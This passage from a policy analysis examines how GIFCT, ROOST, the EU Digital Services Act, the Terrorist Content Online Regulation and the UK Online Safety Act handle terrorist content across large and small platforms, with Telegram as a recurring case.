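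The big companies also hold most of the formal power. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats on the Operating Board, which provides GIFCT's operating budget. The other members elect up to two more companies each year, and chose Discord and Twitch for 2026. GIFCT relied on voluntary donations until it made membership dues compulsory in 2025. The change should make it less dependent on a few donors but could deter the small platforms that Mitts most wants to help. Of the $3.2 million GIFCT spent that year, about $216,000, or 7%, went to incident response and the database. Members presumably bear most of the cost of this work, since they employ the moderators and engineers.

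### Who decides what counts as terrorism

Legal scholars warned before Mitts did about giving a few actors too much power over speech. Stabile links her warning to the work of Danielle Citron, who wrote about "censorship creep", and Evelyn Douek, who wrote about "content cartels". Both criticise platforms for removing material without enough transparency or accountability. "Censorship creep" suggests that a system built for one kind of content may gradually expand to others, while "content cartels" suggests that companies that should be competing may together decide what people can say.

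GIFCT's database began with groups on the United Nations list, then added recordings by attackers in 2019 and manifestos and branded propaganda after a review in 2021. These changes were reasonable, since the original list left out almost all far-right violence, but they also moved the database from a list that governments had agreed on to criteria that GIFCT and its members interpret. About three-quarters of the hashes with a behavioural label now fall under "glorification of terrorist acts", a category that depends heavily on context because the same clip can appear in a recruitment video, a news report or an archive of war crimes.

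The cartel concern also applies to membership, because GIFCT's existing members and its board confirm each new member, which gives companies a say over the admission of their competitors. GIFCT rejected an earlier application from TikTok, for reasons CTC's interviewer called controversial, before admitting it in 2025. Fink said TikTok had worked with GIFCT's staff after the rejection to meet all the criteria.

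American policy has made the question of definitions more urgent. In February 2025 the United States designated several drug cartels and other criminal groups as terrorist organisations, and Canada then designated many of the same groups. Stabile noted that senior officials were also threatening to use counterterrorism powers against civil rights activists and supposed supporters of "Antifa". By the time of Fink's interview, the US government had added at least 25 groups to its list of foreign terrorist organisations in about a year. Many platforms use this list to decide whom to ban, so changes to it can alter moderation in other countries.

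Fink replied that GIFCT's members have always worked with different national lists and that each keeps its own policies. The database classifies material by behaviour or by attack as well as by group, so content can qualify regardless of who made it. This helps with attackers whom no government has listed, as in Christchurch. It offers less protection against a government that applies the word "terrorist" too broadly, because moderators must decide which acts count as terrorism before they apply the glorification label. A company that follows the American list could add material that a European company considers political speech.

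The European company can refuse to act on the hash. This is the system's main safeguard, but it works only if someone reviews the match. A large platform has the resources to review each one, while a small platform may delete whatever the database flags, in effect letting the company that added the hash decide for both. Members can record that they disagree with a hash, but only about 2% of hashes have any feedback. Nearly all of that feedback is favourable, though members chose which hashes to comment on, so it is weak evidence about the other 98%.

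Outsiders can check even less, because a hash does not reveal the file behind it. Sometimes even the company that added the hash no longer has the file, since privacy law limits how long companies can keep removed material. Fink answers complaints about secrecy by pointing to GIFCT's annual transparency reports, its regular consultations and the human rights assessment it commissioned early on. An advisory committee of 18 experts from governments and civil society also comments on its work. These measures let the public see the categories and totals, but they do not let a user whose video was wrongly labelled find out or appeal to GIFCT, so the user has to appeal to each platform separately.

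GIFCT now plans to share more than hashes. It has drawn up a non-disclosure agreement under which investigators at member companies could exchange other signals, and a group meeting in 2026 will examine sharing web addresses and mapping users' journeys. This would fit Mitts's diagnosis better than hash-sharing does, because extremist groups use links and accounts to lead people from one platform to another. But it would also worsen the accountability problem, because a wrongly shared signal about a person could affect them across the internet, whereas a wrongly shared hash affects only one file. GIFCT promises safeguards and consultation with human rights specialists.

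### ROOST and help for small platforms

ROOST deals with a simpler problem, the cost of moderation software. Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, where Mitts is a member, incubated ROOST. ROOST's funders include philanthropic foundations, Google, OpenAI and Roblox. It offers open-source software and shared databases that platforms can use to identify and remove harmful material.

Free software would help a company that wants to moderate but cannot afford to build its own system. The company would still have to pay people who understand the relevant languages and groups to review what the software flags. Sharing ROOST's tools also would not give platforms common standards, since two platforms could run the same program while one deletes every call for violence and the other deletes none.

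ROOST is less exposed than a shared hash database to a departure like X's. A hash database loses value when companies stop adding to it, but open-source code remains available for anyone to use and improve even if a funder loses interest. ROOST's software would still need maintenance.

### What platforms outside these schemes can do

The messaging app TamTam, which removed the Terrorgram channels in 2022 without belonging to GIFCT, had attracted extremists before. Whittaker and Craanen (2025) recount in *The Unintended Consequences of the Removal of Terrorist Content* that after Europol and Telegram jointly removed jihadist material in 2018 and 2019, some of the people affected tried TamTam and other services. If public pressure explains the 2022 removals, as Stabile suggests, then researchers and journalists can sometimes achieve what a membership scheme would. But they have to notice the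 problem first, and they cannot watch every small app.

Whittaker and Craanen use the British video site BitChute to question whether every platform should copy the strict ones. BitChute's founder set it up in 2017 in reaction to removals by larger platforms, and it soon became a haven for the far right. In 2020 researchers found official videos on BitChute from the Islamic State and the neo-Nazi groups Atomwaffen Division and National Action. BitChute then began working with Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps platforms deal with terrorist content, and removed everything the organisation reported. It also added violent extremist groups to its list of banned organisations and let users report videos. Between 2017 and 2021 it grew from two part-time founders to 12 employees, which gave it more capacity to moderate. It still hosts much racist and antisemitic material.

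Whittaker and Craanen want BitChute to delete only illegal terrorist content and to make other extremist material harder to find by ranking it lower or leaving it out of recommendations. BitChute could also promote opposing views and cooperate with the police. They fear that a stricter policy would drive users to encrypted or decentralised services, where recruiters control the conversation and investigators see less. After Parler's shutdown in 2021, for instance, some Trump supporters moved to Telegram channels where violent extremists were trying to recruit them.

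Part of Whittaker and Craanen's case rests on studies, one by Whittaker, which found that terrorists who used social media were less likely to succeed in their plots. This may be because they gave themselves away online. But careless people may both post more and plan worse. If so, keeping them on open platforms would not foil many more attacks. Whittaker and Craanen also call their case somewhat hypothetical, since BitChute might refuse to cooperate. Its founder has objected to YouTube's use of algorithms to bury content, which is much the same as ranking it lower.

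GIFCT's members are also interested in alternatives to removal. At a forum in London in May 2026, Saltman led a session on tools that redirect users to other material, show them tailored messages or restrict access to certain content (GIFCT, 2026). These measures fit the narrow form of convergence that Mitts proposes, under which platforms would still agree to remove terrorist propaganda and calls for violence. They conflict with a broader form that would hold every platform to the same rules on hateful speech, because Whittaker and Craanen would rather some people who post such speech stayed on a site where the police can find them.

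## The Digital Services Act and rules that depend on platform size

GIFCT could not stop X from leaving and cannot make Telegram join, but governments can bind both companies by law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, has applied to the largest online services in the EU since August 2023 and to the rest since February 2024. The DSA gives a service more duties the more it does with users' content and the more people it reaches. Mitts regards such rules as one cause of the unevenness across platforms that extremists exploit.

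### What the DSA requires

Each row of the table adds to the duties in the rows above it. A small firm here means one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million.

| Type of service | Main duties | What small firms escape |
|---|---|---|
| Any intermediary, including internet providers | Name a contact point, publish moderation rules and apply them fairly, report on moderation every year | The yearly report |
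| Hosting services, such as file-sharing sites | Let anyone report illegal content, give users reasons for removals and bans, tell the police about threats to life | Nothing |
| Online platforms, which also spread content to the public | Handle appeals, give priority to reports from approved "trusted flaggers", suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content | Almost everything |
| Very large online platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for a yearly independent audit, give researchers access to data | Nothing |

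Most duties about illegal content begin when someone reports it. Suppose a user reports a terrorist bomb-making manual on a file-sharing site with ten employees. If a diligent company could tell from the report that the manual is illegal, without a detailed legal study, the law treats the company as knowing about it, and the company can lose its protection from liability if it leaves the manual up. These rules apply whatever the site's size. Neither this site nor Facebook has to search everything its users upload, because the DSA rules out any general duty to monitor.

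Only very large platforms must assess, at least once a year, whether their design, their algorithms or the way people use their services could spread illegal content or harm public security, elections or fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. They must then take reasonable measures against those risks. These duties are the main way the DSA addresses lawful extremist posts, such as the toned-down messages that groups write for mainstream sites.

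The measures can include cooperating with other platforms through codes of conduct and crisis protocols, which is close to what Mitts wants, but the DSA makes this optional. It also lets platforms decide which lawful posts to allow, so two very large platforms could have opposite rules on hateful speech and both comply. The DSA therefore does more to align platforms' procedures than their moderation thresholds. It may still narrow the gap between platforms' written rules and how they enforce them, since even a small service must apply the rules it publishes.

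### Telegram and the 45 million threshold

Olaizola Rosenblat notes that Telegram, which has stayed just outside the DSA's top category, is one of the key examples in Mitts's book of how lighter duties turn a platform into a refuge. Someone who accepts this diagnosis of where the legal burden falls could favour a lower threshold, a different test or a voluntary agreement that covers Telegram. Mitts's proposals in TIME and the Columbia interview include neither repealing the DSA nor lowering its threshold.

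Telegram last gave an exact figure in February 2024, when it reported 41 million EU users over the previous six months, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). That August, it said only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million". EU officials considered the failure to give a number a violation in itself and expected an investigation to find more than 45 million users, according to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha (2024), citing the *Financial Times*. In May 2026, Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* still used the same phrase for the six months to August 2025, although the DSA requires new information every six months.

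Telegram is not on the European Commission's list of very large services, updated on 6 November 2026. The company is established in the British Virgin Islands and has its EU legal representative in Brussels, so the Belgian telecoms regulator, BIPT, supervises it. The Commission confirmed this in a written answer to the European Parliament and added that Telegram must still obey the rules for services of its type.

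In *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA*, Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón (2026) argue that the European Commission should designate Telegram as a very large online platform. They point out that under the Commission's guidance, everyone who sees content on a platform counts as a user, and anyone can read a public Telegram channel without subscribing. The Commission could set the counting method in binding rules but has not. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because enough people used Channels, the app's broadcasting feature (European Commission, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026). Channels has 51.7 million EU users.

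Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón also compare moderation on Telegram and WhatsApp Channels. Over the 180 days to July 2026, Telegram recorded about 12,000 moderation decisions in the EU's public database, and WhatsApp Channels more than 194,000. They accept that a higher number can reflect more complaints or excessive removal. Their own research covers pro-Kremlin news channels whose content is mostly lawful, so it provides little evidence of how Telegram treats terrorist material.

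The Commission can designate Telegram without the company's cooperation. It can use any information it has, after giving Telegram ten working days to respond. It has not designated Telegram, possibly because it lacks evidence it could defend in court.

Designation might also change less than Mitts's example implies. The DSA treats a group as public only if people can join without someone approving them, so Telegram's closed groups would not count as part of the platform. X has been in the top category since April 2023, yet far-right groups operate there fairly openly. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for misleading verification badges and problems with its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's corrective plan.

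### The Texas law and the proposed US commission

In their 2022 article, Mitts and Snyder made a similar argument about American proposals. A Texas law covered only platforms with more than 50 million US users, and a bill in Congress would have created a Federal Digital Platform Commission with no authority over small platforms. They worried that people banned from the large platforms might radicalise further on unregulated niche ones.

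This reasoning fits the commission better than it fits the Texas law, which limited moderation by letting Texans sue a large platform if they believed it had censored their posts because of their views. The law would have made it harder for Facebook or Twitter to ban extremists, so fewer of them would have had to move to Gab. In Mitts's terms, the danger was a platform with both a huge audience and weak moderation. She and Snyder warn that "selectively prohibiting" bans can have unintended consequences too, but they do not distinguish this danger from the problem of banned extremists moving to other platforms.

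The Supreme Court had temporarily blocked the Texas law just before the article appeared. An appeals court upheld the law later in 2022. In July 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back to the lower courts. The majority wrote that Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing the law against platforms' moderation of their main feeds, because the First Amendment protects those choices. Congress did not pass the 2022 commission bill.

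The reasoning in *Moody* makes compulsory convergence difficult in the United States as well. If choosing which lawful posts to carry is protected expression, the government will struggle to require platforms to remove such posts, just as it cannot forbid their removal. An American version of Mitts's proposal would have to be largely voluntary or limited to material that is already illegal.

### What Mitts's account of regulation leaves out

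Olaizola Rosenblat thinks Mitts treats regulation almost entirely as rules against categories of harmful speech. Governments also regulate platform design, including features that help extremists find each other. They require companies to publish data about moderation and algorithms, offer appeals, and assess risks. She adds that Mitts sorts laws into those that treat all platforms alike and those that target the biggest, with little discussion of laws that combine the two approaches.

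The DSA's text supports her on both points. Most of its duties concern procedure, and it combines rules for all platforms with extra rules for the largest. The law therefore covers Telegram, which has to act on reports of illegal content but doesn't have to study and address how extremists use its service. The gap Mitts describes is real, but narrower than her Telegram example might suggest.

Olaizola Rosenblat also objects to Mitts grouping the UK's Online Safety Act with the DSA. The British law covers any site where users can share content or interact, including games, dating apps and messaging services. Olaizola Rosenblat describes the DSA as applying to services that spread information to an unlimited public. This is true of its rules for online platforms but not of its rules for hosts, so the two laws are somewhat more alike than she suggests.

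They differ more in how they treat risk. More than 100,000 services probably fall under the British law, according to Bradley's *Addressing Illegal Harms on Small and Emerging Platforms* (2025), a policy brief for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. Parliament amended the bill so that a service could fall into the most heavily regulated category because of either its size or its features. The regulator, Ofcom, set up a taskforce in 2024 for "small but risky" services. Campaigners still fear that some dangerous small platforms will escape the strictest duties. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Telegram and its compliance with duties* (2026), opened on 21 April, shows that the British law can apply to Telegram without a dispute over whether it has 45 million users, though the case concerns child sexual abuse material.

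### The EU's rule on terrorist content

Another EU law, the Terrorist Content Online Regulation, has applied to hosts of every size since June 2022. It lets an authority in any member state order a host to remove a particular item within an hour, wherever the host has its headquarters. According to BIPT's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Belgian prosecutors can check foreign orders for serious violations of fundamental rights, and BIPT can fine a host that breaks the rules up to 4% of its global turnover.

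An authority can also declare a host "exposed" to terrorist content, for instance after two removal orders in 12 months. The host must then take its own measures against such content. It must report on them within three months and then every year, as BIPT's *Obligations imposed to the service provider exposed to terrorist content* sets out. The measures must suit the host's resources, and authorities can consider a firm's size when setting penalties. Ireland's regulator declared X, TikTok and Instagram exposed in November 2024.

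This is the existing law that most resembles what Mitts proposed in TIME. It covers a narrow kind of content, sets a specific deadline and applies to small hosts as well as large ones. BIPT received notice of 454 cross-border orders under the law in 2024, according to Euronews (2025), and 212 in 2025. All of them concerned Telegram. BIPT was still assessing Telegram's compliance in 2025 and said the assessment could lead to a penalty.

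The fall does not show that Telegram had half as much terrorist content. German police orders to all hosts fell by about the same proportion, from 482 to 245. *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026), from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that hosts were removing more material after a simple request, so no order was needed. Hosts failed to carry out only 0.8% of the German orders, and the police say that even Telegram complies, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026).

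That is a better record than Telegram's reputation would suggest, but a request has no legal force, and the host judges the material by its own rules. Bradley notes that requests also come with fewer checks than orders. As authorities rely on them more, outcomes again depend on each platform's policies and goodwill, an unevenness that a common law should have reduced.

### Evidence from small platforms

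Bradley used a commercial dataset of links posted in core Islamic State and al-Qaeda channels between April 2024 and April 2025. The 20 most-linked services received about 37,000 links, counting duplicates. Half the links led to two Rocket.Chat servers run by people connected with the two groups, and 16% led to Telegram. Most of the rest went to privacy-focused messaging apps, file-sharing sites and websites that extremists run themselves. None of the 20 is on the Commission's list of very large platforms.

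The links show where jihadists keep their material but don't measure how many people see it. They also cover only the groups that big platforms police most strictly, and a list for the far right would probably look different. Still, they show the limits of lowering the DSA's threshold. A threshold of 20 million users would bring Telegram into the top category but leave out the file-sharing sites and the Rocket.Chat servers. Bradley expects authorities to deal with extremist-run sites through the companies that provide their domain names and hosting.

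He also found that governments were barely using their powers. In May 2025 the Commission took five countries to court for failing to appoint or empower a national DSA regulator. By then, only three of 28 authorities had opened investigations into particular companies. X reported five removal orders from EU governments over six months of 2024, while Facebook, Instagram and TikTok each reported several hundred. Many small hosts did not know about the terrorist content rules, and some that knew about them saw little reason to engage before a regulator contacted them.

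Bradley recommends that regulators pay outside researchers for current data on where illegal material appears, and build a shared database of platforms and the countries responsible for them. He also recommends ranking platforms by risk, using measures such as the amount of illegal content and how quickly a company removes it. He wants regulators to warn each other before acting against one platform, because its users may move. When Telegram announced a crackdown in September 2024, after French police arrested its chief executive, some white supremacists left for SimpleX, a British messaging app. Bradley turns Mitts's argument about displacement into advice for regulators, with more detail than she gives about who should do what.

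### Size or risk

A size threshold is sensible if the main harm is mass exposure. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population, and a bad recommendation algorithm on a service that large can affect more people than anything a small forum does. Compliance also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A €500,000 audit would take 5% of the revenue of a company that brings in €10 million, but a negligible share of Meta's. Heavy duties for every platform could therefore protect the largest companies from competitors, or push small ones to delete anything doubtful.

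But small platforms can also do harm. The widely watched copy of the Buffalo attack video was on Streamable, which few people would have called a major platform. More than 47,000 Facebook posts linked to that copy. A regulator that looked only at size would have found the links on Facebook but missed the site that hosted the video. Streamable has since joined GIFCT.

Broader rules can go wrong, as they have in Britain. The regulator Ofcom had used an earlier law on video sites to persuade BitChute to triple its moderation team. But in April 2025 BitChute, Gab and the forum Kiwi Farms blocked British users, citing the Online Safety Act. The blocks made the sites harder to reach in Britain, although people can still get around them with a virtual private network. They also ended whatever influence Ofcom had over the sites' moderation. Some small communities with no record of illegal content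 also closed or blocked British users.

European enforcement in 2026 has still depended on platform size. The Commission fined the shopping sites Temu €200 million in May and AliExpress €550 million in July under the DSA. On 31 August it designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms, and their extra duties begin four months after notification. Roblox has 46.6 million EU users, barely above the threshold. Extremists have used games to recreate mass shootings, and the risk would be nearly the same if Roblox had 44 million users and fell below the threshold.

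The EU could keep the 45-million-user threshold for the full set of duties and require a shorter risk assessment from any platform that authorities have declared exposed to terrorist content. This would base the requirement on evidence of misuse and avoid most disputes about how to count users. Telegram would easily qualify, since it received 212 removal orders in a year and two are usually enough. But the number of orders also depends on where the police look. X received five in six months, which probably understates how much terrorist content was on the site, and a small host that nobody monitors would receive none.
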